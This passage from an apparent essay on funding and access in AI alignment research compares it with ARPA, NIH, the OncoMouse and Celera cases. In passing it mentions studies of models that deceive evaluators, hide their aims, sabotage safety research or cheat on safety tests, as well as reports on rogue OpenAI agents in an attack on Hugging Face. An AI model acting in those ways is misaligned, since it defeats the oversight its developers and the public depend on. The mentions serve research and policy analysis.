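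Mansfield had hoped that the National Science Foundation would take over whatever research the defence agencies dropped. In 1972 it took over ARPA's interdisciplinary materials science laboratories at a dozen universities, but it never did the same for AI. ARPA (renamed DARPA that year) continued to provide most American support for AI research through the 1990s, while the National Science Foundation, NIH and NASA mostly funded applications relevant to their own missions. The materials laboratories had the advantage of moving as a package, with their staff and buildings, whereas AI researchers who wanted to leave ARPA would have had to find new money project by project.

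ARPA's total spending on AI later grew enormously. In 1983 the agency began Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion over ten years and had military goals such as a self-driving vehicle. Laboratories that had been built on undirected research had to accept the new terms or shrink. ARPA therefore caused much of the disruption that people fear when a funder leaves, even though it kept funding the field.

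American AI laboratories would probably have lost some of their freedom even without the Mansfield Amendment. AI researchers had made bold predictions, others had inflated these into excessive claims, and patrons were growing impatient. Britain had no such amendment, but its government cut AI funding after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on the field in 1973. The amendment, however, came out of an argument about the military's role in science during the Vietnam War, and nothing AI researchers did in their laboratories could have changed the outcome of that argument.

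### The malaria memo

In late 2007 Dr Arata Kochi, head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme, wrote a memo to the organisation's director-general criticising the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, which had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000. Donald McNeil reported the memo in the New York Times in February 2008. Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were now locked into a "cartel" because their funding was linked. He said that they all had an interest in protecting one another's work, which made it hard to find independent reviewers. He also objected that the foundation made its decisions in a closed process and answered only to itself.

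Kochi's main example was a proposal to give infants an antimalarial drug at their routine vaccinations, whether or not they were ill. He thought the evidence for recommending it was weak, and he said that the Gates Foundation and the scientists it funded had pushed for it aggressively.

The foundation's head of global health, Tadataka Yamada, denied that it held its scientists captive and said that it encouraged outside review. Another reply is that many of the scientists whose independence worried Kochi might not have been working on malaria at all without the foundation. In the late 1990s, worldwide spending on malaria research was as low as $84 million a year.

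A committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2008 that the drug proposal deserved further investment, although the foundation had asked for that review. In a pooled analysis of six placebo-controlled trials, published in 2009, the treatment cut malaria cases in the first year of life by about 30%. The World Health Organization recommended it in 2010.

Kochi may still have been right about the reviewers. Scientists who depend on the same funder can back a good idea, but outsiders would still have trouble telling it from a bad one. Researchers eventually settled the matter by running trials and counting sick children. Alignment researchers have no comparable test for systems much more capable than today's, so a mistaken consensus about those systems could last much longer than one about malaria.

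### Coefficient Giving's share of alignment philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders of AI safety, including Manifund itself.

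| Funder | Gave in 2025 ($ million) | Expected for 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient's share was therefore 72% in 2025 and should fall to 54% in 2026. Its giving should more than double, but the other funders expect to give more than five times as much as they did in 2025.

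The numbers are rough, and Manifund describes many of them as best guesses. Some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, which makes small grants of its own. The figures cover AI safety in general, including policy and training programmes, with no separate figure for alignment research. They leave out spending by governments and AI companies. The 2026 column consists largely of plans, and the OpenAI Foundation had not yet published a list of the safety-related grants it described in June. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share for 2026 is 62%.

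A second figure for 2025 comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which reports that the funder committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. Using this figure lowers the 2025 share to 69%, which hardly affects the conclusion.

A funder's dominance depends not only on its share of funding but also on whether its grantees could get money elsewhere. In 2025, Coefficient's grantees mostly couldn't. The other listed funders gave $157 million in total, which would have replaced only 38% of Coefficient's money even if they had dropped all their own grantees. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that many groups in the field got about 80% of their budget from Good Ventures. The other funders' planned giving for 2026 would cover 85% of Coefficient's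 on the same unrealistic assumption, but the biggest grants would still be very hard to replace. Coefficient has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and only two of the other 12 funders expect to give that much in the whole year.

The field has already lost funding suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on a cryptocurrency fortune, started making grants for AI safety and other causes in 2022 and stopped that November when the FTX exchange collapsed. Some people had left their jobs for projects it was supposed to support. Good Ventures has since stopped funding whole categories of work, including research on whether AI systems might be sentient and the work of groups tied to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations.

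A small funder can also matter more than its share of the money suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund never gave more than a few million dollars a year, but until 2024 that paid for 100 to 200 grants a year, many of them to individuals. It made only 20 in 2025, by Manifund's count, and closed in August 2026. For an independent researcher with an unusual idea, losing the fund may have mattered more than a fall of several million dollars in Coefficient's budget. Newer programmes now fill some of the gap, and by November BlueDot had made more than 1,200 grants averaging about $7,000.

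### What Coefficient has chosen to fund

The best-known accusation of distortion comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2024. Using Open Philanthropy's public database, it found $28 million in technical safety grants for that year, 68% of which was for evaluations and benchmarks. Funding for other technical safety work had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. The post expressed concern that evaluations would tell people when AI had become dangerous without doing anything to prevent it.

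That count took a few hours, relied mostly on grant names, and was done before the year ended. Most of the evaluation grants also came from a single call for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* later gave full-year figures of about $25 million for benchmarks out of roughly $50 million for technical safety research, which puts the benchmark share closer to half. If the two counts used similar categories, funding for other technical research fell by about 60% from 2022, rather than by more than 80%.

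Benchmarks are a good example of research that policymakers can easily understand, and Open Philanthropy was pleased that the American and British governments were using some of the ones it had funded. But it attributed the low total to trouble hiring senior people and disappointing results from earlier technical grants. It admitted it had spent too slowly and had not realised soon enough that better models were making technical research more useful.

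A few months later, Open Philanthropy tried to catch up with *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which closed in April 2025 and offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas. These included finding inputs that make models misbehave, testing whether a model only pretends to be aligned during training, and reading a model's intentions from its internal workings. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and set a high bar for three others: more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. It acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew.

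This is far broader than a programme of benchmarks, although a separate call for capability evaluations was open at the time. It also clearly shows how a funder's tastes can shape a field. A researcher with a new approach to superintelligence had to meet a higher standard at the organisation with most of the money because of a small team's judgement about what was worth its time. That judgement may have been right, since conceptual proposals are hard to assess and a funder that can't tell good ones from bad ones has some reason to be strict.

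Coefficient's preferences then changed again. Besides the grant to Resolution, it approved $10 million in 2026 to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Neither grant suggests that Coefficient is interested only in test scores.

None of these figures shows how far Coefficient has distorted alignment research. Measuring that would require knowing what its applicants would have worked on otherwise, and whether the people it rejected gave up or found money elsewhere. A funder that pays for neglected work will also have a portfolio that looks lopsided. There is some evidence against a strong effect. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* found that most published alignment work trains models to raise one overall score. Open Philanthropy warned in its call that capable systems could subvert training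 on human feedback, the best-known method of this kind, and asked for alternatives. So the field's largest philanthropist probably wasn't what was drawing researchers to that approach in 2025.

### Size, or the number of people who decide

NIH dominates American biomedical research, yet few people say that biologists all think alike, which suggests that a funder's large share of the money may not be harmful in itself. One explanation is that NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres, and panels of outside scientists score most of the proposals they receive. A biologist whose proposal scores poorly with one panel can often submit it to another.

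The Virus Cancer Program allows a rough comparison within NIH, because the complaints about conformity were about its contracts rather than the agency's ordinary virology grants. NIH funded both, so a likely cause of the difference is how many people independently decided what to fund, though the contracts also had a narrower goal.

By this measure, alignment is much more concentrated than biomedicine. In late 2025, three grant investigators were handling Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants, which totaled more than $140 million that year. Its AI teams have since grown to 43 people, by Manifund's count, but Coefficient says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved Tsimerman's $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

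Working this way makes sense because an NIH application can easily take most of a year, which is a long time if dangerous AI is six years away. ARPA's managers were quick for the same reason, and they did much of their best work before anyone made them justify each project. Coefficient also has some internal variety, with one team planning for transformative AI within the next few years and others covering a range of timelines.

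Having more decision-makers doesn't guarantee a wider range of opinions. NIH's panels tended to favour fashionable topics, as virologists found when the contracts ended. In alignment, some people hold roles at several funders. Ajeya Cotra, who managed Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants until 2024, is on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. So is JueYan Zhang, who runs another fund on Manifund's list. The head of the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, also evaluates grants for a pooled fund called Lightcone Commons.

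Still, the choice of evaluators matters a great deal, because different evaluators can reach quite different results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divided its main 2026 round into three tracks with separate recommenders. It expected one track, the Freedom Track, to distribute $2 million to $4 million, but the recommendations came to $31 million.

Having many people decide what to fund does not, however, protect a field when its funder withdraws. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled roughly 2,000 NIH grants within a few months, though courts later restored some of them. Panels of independent scientists had approved the research but could not protect it, because all the money came from one government. Alignment has a smaller version of this problem. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round and part of Lightcone Commons' first round. His money at SFF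 does reduce conformity, because SFF's recommenders make judgements that Coefficient's staff might not. But if he lost his fortune or his interest in AI, Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons would all lose funding at once.

Whether a funder's size matters depends on the harm. One rich donor can reduce conformity in a field by delegating decisions to many people who disagree, but protecting the field from a sudden withdrawal of funding requires donors whose wealth and motives are independent of one another.

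### The case for several large funders

If Coefficient split into two funders half its size, with separate staff and donors, alignment would be safer from both harms. A group that lost one funder could survive on the other while it looked for more money. A researcher could get a second opinion from somebody with enough money to act on it. The funders could also specialise, since checking a $100 million grant has little in common with deciding whether to give a student $10,000.

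In October 2026, SFF withdrew a grant it had recommended for an alignment researcher because it objected to his public statements. A funder is entitled to do that, and the statements may have justified the withdrawal. But this power is more worrying when a field has only one funder, because a researcher who disagrees with it in public could lose their only source of money.

One serious objection to having more funders is the unilateralist's curse, described by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. If several people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens. A bad project that four funders reject can go ahead because a fifth likes it.

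Suppose each funder has a 40% chance of backing a good project and a 10% chance of backing a harmful one. With five funders who judge independently, a good project has a 92% chance of finding at least one backer, and a harmful project has a 41% chance. Moving from one funder to five adds 52 percentage points for the good project and 31 for the harmful one. If good and harmful projects are equally common, five funders are better than one as long as the average harmful project does less than about 1.7 times as much harm as the average good project does good. If only one project in ten is harmful, that threshold rises to about 15 times.

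Most alignment projects are probably not harmful, so this arithmetic is fairly encouraging. But the exceptions could be very bad, such as research that makes AI systems much more capable or makes a company comfortable deploying a dangerous model. Funders have no common check for research that advances capabilities. They could discuss risky projects with each other and decide separately on the rest. SFF has taken a step towards this by asking a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The panel cannot veto anything, so SFF can still make mistakes, but it is less likely to make them out of ignorance.

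A single funder can also make the error that underlies the curse. It can be too optimistic about a harmful project, and may then give it $100 million.

A more practical objection is that there aren't enough people to run new funders. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth. The OpenAI Foundation has already hired the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, and three months later Schmidt still listed no successor on its website. By Manifund's count, the OpenAI Foundation has three publicly named people working on AI resilience, its term for this kind of work, and may give away $250 million in 2026. That is about $83 million per person, compared with $13 million at Coefficient. If new foundations mostly hire staff from old ones, donors will pay to run more organisations without getting much more judgement about what to fund.

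One way around this is to let people who wouldn't join a foundation make grants. *Regranting in 2026* argues that it is easier to find talented individuals, give each a budget and increase it if their grants turn out well than to scale up a professional staff. SFF already does something similar, with around 40 people who can each approve roughly $400,000 to $500,000. This system is untidy and suits small grants better than large ones. SFF's 2026 round, which relied on many part-time evaluators, caused delays and confusion, and some applications that evaluators recommended never received money. But for a researcher whose idea doesn't interest Coefficient, 40 chances at a small grant may help more than another large foundation with similar tastes.

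### Money from OpenAI and Anthropic shares

The new funders may well come from the AI industry. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a forecast by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. The figure is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She valued the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion, and assumed that they would give away 10% a year.

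Both companies' share prices could fall a long way before anyone sells, and most of the money will go to other causes. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities, for example, also include curing diseases. But 3% of $37 billion would still exceed what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, so alignment could soon have several funders of that size.

TNW warns that if AI shares crash, the money for scrutinising AI will disappear just as the case for scrutiny gets stronger. That would be true of a crash caused by a serious accident, but after one caused by disappointing products, companies would have less money and weaker models, and would probably pose less danger. If AI keeps advancing quickly, share prices will tend to rise, and donors will have more to give when alignment research is most urgent. The link between funding and share prices may therefore be useful on balance, except if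 a disaster or a strict new law destroys the companies' value.

The effect on opinions is harder to defend. A donor who holds Anthropic shares could sincerely prefer research on making the next model safe to research suggesting that nobody should build it. If most new donors share that preference, a field with ten large funders could have a narrower range of views than it had under Coefficient. But people who work in AI do not all think alike. More than 900 employees of Anthropic and OpenAI signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, even though a slower pace might make their shares less valuable.

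Some funders limit their own financial ties to AI companies. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. In October 2026, Coefficient said it would by default give shares from its investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy grants stay independent of the companies' fortunes. This policy covers Coefficient's own investments, but it can't remove the financial interests of a donor who already holds shares.

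Independence matters most for research that examines the companies directly. Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, had a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient. The grant came mainly from a fortune made at Facebook, so OpenAI's value hardly affected whether Redwood could pay its staff. An investigator who relied on the OpenAI Foundation would be in a much weaker position. Having five foundations to choose from would also help little if all five held shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, because a scandal at either company could reduce several of their budgets at once.

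## Research tools owned by companies: the OncoMouse and Celera's gene data

A researcher with no funding from the AI industry may still have to study a model that OpenAI or Anthropic owns, on terms the company sets. Biologists have had this problem with mice and gene sequences, and economists have measured some of the harm to their research.

### DuPont's mice

In the 1980s biologists found several ways to alter a mouse's genes. Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah and his collaborators learned to delete a chosen gene, which produces a "knock-out" mouse. Philip Leder at Harvard, with some funding from the chemical company DuPont, inserted genes that made mice prone to cancer, creating what became known as the OncoMouse. DuPont scientists developed Cre-lox, a method for switching off a gene in one organ while leaving it on elsewhere.

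The University of Utah held a patent on knock-out mice but never enforced it. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit breeder in Maine, supplied them at roughly the cost of production. DuPont controlled the patents on the other two methods and wanted every laboratory using those methods to take out a licence. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) reports that licensees had to send DuPont yearly progress reports and accept limits on passing mice to colleagues. DuPont also had what lawyers call a reach-through right, which entitled it to a share of the revenue from anything licensees later sold that the mice had helped them develop.

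Very few universities signed. Some scientists shared mice informally, against their universities' advice, and in 1992 the Jackson Laboratory's director announced that he would supply OncoMice without a licence. Cre-lox mice were harder to get. No open repository stocked them before 1998, and a colleague who had made one might expect co-authorship in return for sharing it. A laboratory could make its own mouse, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe DuPont's patents.

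NIH, by then directed by the oncogene researcher Harold Varmus, eventually negotiated on the scientists' behalf. DuPont and NIH agreed terms for Cre-lox in the summer of 1998. Terms for the OncoMouse followed a year later, after four years of talks, according to Fenwick's *Managing Innovation*. Academic laboratories now needed only a one-page form and a free licence for their whole institution, and the Jackson Laboratory could supply both kinds of mouse. DuPont gave up its reach-through claims on academic research, but NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* stressed that the company could still earn money from commercial uses.

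### Counting the follow-on research

The agreements changed the terms for only two kinds of mouse, so Murray and colleagues could use the others as a comparison group. They identified 2,171 mice first described in articles published between 1987 and 1998. The agreements covered 130 of these (102 Onco and 28 Cre-lox), and the comparison group consisted of 1,895 knock-out mice and 146 with natural mutations. Biologists who use a mouse normally cite the article that introduced it, so citations roughly measure use.

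Murray and colleagues compared changes in citations to OncoMice with changes in citations to similar knock-out mice. Suppose citations to an OncoMouse rose from 10 a year to 14 after the agreement, while citations to a similar knock-out mouse rose from 10 to 11. Something other than the agreement was probably raising interest in both, so they would attribute only the difference, three citations a year, to the agreement. They also adjusted for the age of each article and for lasting differences between mice, and they left out the first two years because new experiments take time to reach print.

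| Citations to the newly opened mice | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| First three years after the two-year gap | +22% |
| Later years | +43% |
| From senior scientists who had not cited that mouse before | +38% |
| From senior scientists who had | +13% (could be chance) |
| Keywords new to that mouse | +26% |
| Keywords already linked to it | −7.5% (could be chance) |

Most of the extra research came from newcomers, and much of it was on new subjects. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains why we might expect this. A laboratory that already has the mice and a productive line of work can carry on, but another laboratory with an odd idea won't pay a high price just to test it.

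The two agreements also seem to have helped different kinds of research. After the Cre-lox agreement, citations in basic-science journals more than doubled, while those in applied journals didn't change. The OncoMouse agreement raised citations in applied journals by 57% and had no clear effect in basic ones. A plausible explanation is that the Cre-lox agreement gave scientists access to the mice themselves, whereas they could already get an OncoMouse and gained freedom from DuPont's claims on anything they developed with it. However, the evidence for this comes from only 28 mice.

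Murray and colleagues explain their results with a model of academic freedom. A scientist who comes across an idea wants to take its obvious next step with probability α. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the idea advances with probability αp. Open access lets somebody from another project take the step that the first scientist didn't want, with probability φ, which raises the chance to [α + (1 − α)φ]p. With α at 0.5 and both p and φ at 0.4, it rises from 20% to 28%. A company gains less from open access because it can order an employee to take the next step. So Bush's case for letting scientists choose their own problems assumes they can get what they need to work on them.

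Some of the 30% gain is probably displacement, since a biologist who switched from a knock-out mouse to a Cre-lox one added to the measured gain without adding any research. DuPont and NIH also chose when to sign, though Murray and colleagues found no sign that interest in the affected mice was already growing faster beforehand. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) also found no fall in the creation of new mice, which had been a worry because scientists could no longer restrict their use.

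### Celera's genes

Celera Genomics, a company that Craig Venter founded in 1998, tried to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. The project's scientists released their data daily, whereas Celera planned to sell access to a database and publish quarterly. When the scientists objected, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never" (*The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*).

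Celera's terms applied to a gene only until the public project sequenced it too, which took up to two years. According to NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation*, the company held about 6% of roughly 28,000 known genes under these terms, and all of them were public by the end of 2003. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) compares these genes with ones that had always been public. Celera's genes later had 20% to 30% less scientific research and development of products such as diagnostic tests. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended, perhaps because scientists had already built up knowledge of other genes and preferred to keep working on those.

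The public project may have sequenced the most interesting genes first and left Celera with less interesting ones, which would exaggerate the loss. Williams tried a range of comparisons to guard against this and kept finding a loss of about the same size.

Six years later, however, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later research or investment. Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, because patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, which would have made a simple comparison with other genes misleading. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes the outcome partly luck.

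Both findings can be right, because a patent and a private database restrict different things. A patent applicant has to publish the sequence, so university scientists can read it and usually study the gene without hearing from the owner. Celera relied mainly on contracts, so people had to accept its conditions before they saw the data, and a firm that wanted to sell a test had to negotiate. The length of the restriction can't explain the difference, since a patent lasts about 20 years and Celera's terms lasted two years at most. Knock-out mice fit the same pattern, since they were also patented but anyone could order them.

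The important factor, then, seems to be whether the owner controls access to the thing itself. In this respect, a frontier model is much more like Celera's database or a Cre-lox mouse than like a patented gene, because its weights sit on the company's servers and outsiders can do only what the company's software and contracts allow. Celera held 6% of the genes, so a frustrated biologist could work on a different one, whereas AI companies control nearly all the frontier models.

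### What each level of access allows

The table lists the main levels of access to a model. They aren't strictly ordered, since someone who has a released model's weights may still know nothing about the company's unreleased models. "Activations" are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input.

| Access | What a researcher can do | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read the answers | Does the model behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it? |
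| Fine-tuning | Train a copy further on chosen examples | How much bad training data does it take to spoil the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks? |
| Weights and activations | Read and change what happens inside the model | When the model gives a false answer, does it hold the true one internally? |
| Training checkpoints | Compare copies saved at different stages of training | When did the model start to hide its aims, and what in its training caused that? |
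| Unreleased models | Test systems that only the company uses | Would the model sabotage safety research that the company gives it to do? |

*Emergent Misalignment* reports an experiment in which outside researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code through a service the company sells. They could not look inside the model to see why it then misbehaved on other tasks. OpenAI's researchers could, but outside groups had to look for the cause in open-weight models.

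OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give outside researchers free credits, mainly for queries. The credits are useful, but more queries do little for a researcher who wants to know what goes on inside a model. The difference between the mice suggests that opening up a tool nobody could get does more for basic research than easing the terms on one people already had.

Limiting researchers to queries may also influence which research looks worth funding. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 specialists rated areas of AI reliability and security on importance and on whether $10 million over two years would bring clear progress. Six of the ten most promising areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and researchers can do much of that work by querying a model. The specialists rated work on understanding a model's internal reasoning as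 very important but didn't expect $10 million to achieve much. The ratings are fragile, since only three or four people scored some of the top areas, and deep questions may be slow to answer even with full access. But low tractability ratings may partly reflect companies' access rules, so funders could be mistaken in attributing them to the science alone. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to frontier models.

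### How a model differs from a mouse

A mouse from 1993 could still be a good research tool in 2006, and the gains from opening access to the mice kept growing for years. Companies replace frontier AI models within months. If somebody spent four years negotiating access to one model, as NIH did for the OncoMouse, the company would probably withdraw that model before the talks ended. A useful agreement would therefore have to cover future models and require the company to keep old ones available long enough for other scientists to repeat experiments.

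DuPont's main business was chemicals, and most people who wanted its mice worked in universities. AI companies, by contrast, are among the largest employers of alignment researchers, and those researchers have access to their company's weights, checkpoints and unreleased models. A closed model therefore doesn't stop alignment research the way DuPont's terms stopped some mouse research, and the 30% figure would be a poor guide to how much alignment research is being lost.

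The loss is more likely to be in the variety of research. Employees have good access, but they are a fairly small group, and their employer can choose their projects and decide what they publish. The mouse agreements mostly brought in newcomers, who matter more in a field whose researchers are unsure what questions to ask than they did in mouse genetics. Some researchers will join a company to gain access, which leaves fewer people who can criticise the company without risking their jobs.

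A third difference counts against openness. Someone with the weights of a frontier model may be able to strip out its safeguards and use it for a cyberattack, a risk the OncoMouse did not pose, and a company cannot take back weights it has published. This is a good reason for caution, though a company free to set its own terms can also use it as an excuse for secrecy. The case for caution is strongest when it comes to handing over weights. A researcher who studies activations on the company's own machines, under supervision, creates much less risk, though anyone who learns how a model's safeguards work also learns something about how to defeat them.

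### Whether open-weight models are enough

The best reply is that outsiders don't need the companies' models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. A biologist without a Cre-lox mouse needed at least 18 months to make one, but an alignment researcher who is refused a model can wait about four months, download one that is about as capable, and use it as she likes.

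This reply is convincing for much of the field. Someone developing a way to detect lies from a model's activations needs a capable model that lies, and it hardly matters who made it. If the research has a nine-year lag, as directed basic research did in Project Hindsight, four more months will rarely make a difference. Foundations that want more independent research on how models work internally could probably achieve a lot by paying for the chips to run large open-weight models.

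Open-weight models are less useful for answering questions about a particular company's system. Finding that an open-weight model doesn't sabotage safety research is some evidence about similar models, but it can't show that the next Claude won't, because the two may have been trained quite differently. Virologists faced a similar problem, and there was a long argument over whether Rous's findings in chickens held for other animals. Publishing the final weights also doesn't reveal how training produced the model's behavior. Some groups, such as the Allen Institute for AI, release checkpoints and training data, but their models are well short of the frontier.

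Nobody can study an unreleased model by examining an open-weight one either. The unreleased model's developers may use it for months on their own research before outsiders see anything like it, and it may first have the chance to do something dangerous during those months.

The lag also matters more when AI is advancing quickly. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete nearly doubles in four months. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), uses a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts in 18 months. Outsiders who were four months behind would miss more than a fifth of that period. The lag could grow, because companies can stop releasing weights whenever they like.

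### Who could bargain with the companies

NIH had a strong position in its talks with DuPont because it was the main funder of the scientists who wanted the mice and could negotiate once for thousands of laboratories. DuPont also had little to lose, since hardly any universities had been signing its licences and it kept its commercial rights. An AI company would give up more. It would have to supervise visiting researchers, supply chips for their experiments, and risk leaks of valuable methods. The researchers might also find something that made the product look dangerous.

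Coefficient Giving is alignment research's nearest equivalent to NIH. It could draw up a standard access agreement and ask the companies for it on behalf of all its grantees, which would at least save each of them from negotiating alone. But its funds are small compared with the companies' revenues, and the companies don't need its grants, so it couldn't pressure them by withholding money.

The companies' own researchers have more leverage than any foundation. They are hard to replace, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter showed that many will take a public stand. If enough of them made outside access a condition of staying, managers would have to take it seriously. But outside access is a less motivating cause than the survival of humanity, and some employees may not want outsiders competing with them for discoveries.

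Insurers are another possibility. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a carefully designed requirement for AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through an insurer they own jointly. Insurers in other industries have audited their customers and paid for safety research. An insurer liable for a catastrophe would want to know what was inside the models, and it could refuse to cover a company that wouldn't show it. Trout, who works in the AI insurance business, thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless a government requires it.

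That leaves governments themselves. They can offer contracts and help with security, and they can also compel access by law.

### Checking a model and doing research on it

Most of the access that governments and companies have promised since the summer of 2026 is for checking whether a model meets some standard or has a known problem, and reporting the result to the company or a regulator. A researcher needs to choose the question, pursue unexpected findings and publish the answer. The same person could do both kinds of work with the same data, but under quite different rules.

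Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let in outside evaluators. These evaluators, and the auditors in the White House accord, could give outsiders a view of unreleased models, which is the hardest level of access to get. Their value to alignment research depends on details such as whether evaluators may publish without the company's consent and whether other scientists can see the underlying data. If an auditor finds that a model cheats on safety tests but may tell only the board, the auditor has helped the company without adding to what the field knows.

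Checking can still produce research. In August METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Redwood Research both published reports on how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone studying how AI agents co-operate could learn from these reports. But the investigators had access because of an embarrassing accident, which also determined what they investigated.

The European Union has gone further than voluntary promises. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if those don't settle the matter, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then provide access, which can extend to source code, or face a fine. The Commission has these powers to find out whether a company is obeying the law or a model poses a large-scale risk, so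 they don't help a university scientist who wants to know when deception first appears in training.

Legislators could have written it differently. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large online platforms to give data to approved researchers studying certain social risks. An equivalent law for frontier models would come closest to what NIH obtained from DuPont. It would have to guard against theft and misuse, probably by having researchers work on the company's machines, and keep the company from approving only friendly researchers.

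### Who pays for the computing

A researcher with full access to a frontier model still needs many chips to run experiments, and the company needs those chips too. Trout argues that AI companies spend too little on safety research because the research has high fixed costs and rivals benefit from the results. Promises to spend more have not always lasted. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years, but it dissolved the team responsible within a year.

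Gan asks where extra computing for safety should come from if a regulator required it. In his baseline, a company uses 50% of its chips for research on more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. To double the safety share, the company could take five percentage points from customers, who would lose a ninth of their computing while capability research continued at full speed. It could instead take them from capability research. Gan assumes that the speed of this research rises with the square root of its computing, so cutting its share from 50% to 45% would slow it by only about 5%. Safety researchers would then have slightly more time before each new level of capability, but customers would wait longer for better models.

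Whether taking computing from customers or from capability research causes the smaller loss depends on what happens to the chips when the push for greater capability ends. If customers can use all the freed chips, their share jumps from 45% to 95%. Finishing early is then worth a lot to them, and they lose less by giving up some computing now. If customers can't use the freed chips, they lose little from delay, and capability research should give up computing as well. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers would end up with 63.5% of the chips. The answer also depends on how the company uses its chips today. One leading AI company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that, at that level, taking computing from capability research causes the smaller loss whatever happens to the chips afterwards.

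Gan estimates that extra safety research at customers' expense, with more of it done early, would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger was smaller. This would mean giving up roughly two months' worth of customer services. These numbers depend on assumptions and shouldn't be taken as forecasts. One assumption is that computing used for safety reliably produces safety knowledge, which someone who thinks alignment lacks a basic science would doubt. The case for starting early doesn't depend on the precise figures, because knowledge gained early can reduce every later danger. A regulator would also have trouble enforcing a split between safety and other work, since a company can describe a good deal of capability research as safety work.

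The model does not cover who should do the safety research, and a company could meet any quota with its own staff. A regulator could require it to reserve part of the quota for outsiders. One-tenth of a 5% safety share would be half a per cent of the company's chips. If all of that came out of the customers' share, they would lose about 1% of their computing, while university researchers could run experiments they cannot afford now. Who allocated the time would matter a great deal. NIH's agreement with DuPont freed scientists from reporting their work to the company each year, and a researcher who had to justify each experiment to OpenAI would be in the same position as a biologist before 1998.

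## Public programmes built on the older models: Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project

The British government has used two older models of science funding to support AI safety research. Safeguarded AI follows ARPA and gives a budget to a programme director with a technical idea. The Alignment Project is a grant competition with expert reviewers, much like NIH's, but it also tries to bring in people from other disciplines. Both programmes are young, so they offer more evidence about how to choose projects and change plans than about how to make AI safe.

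### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

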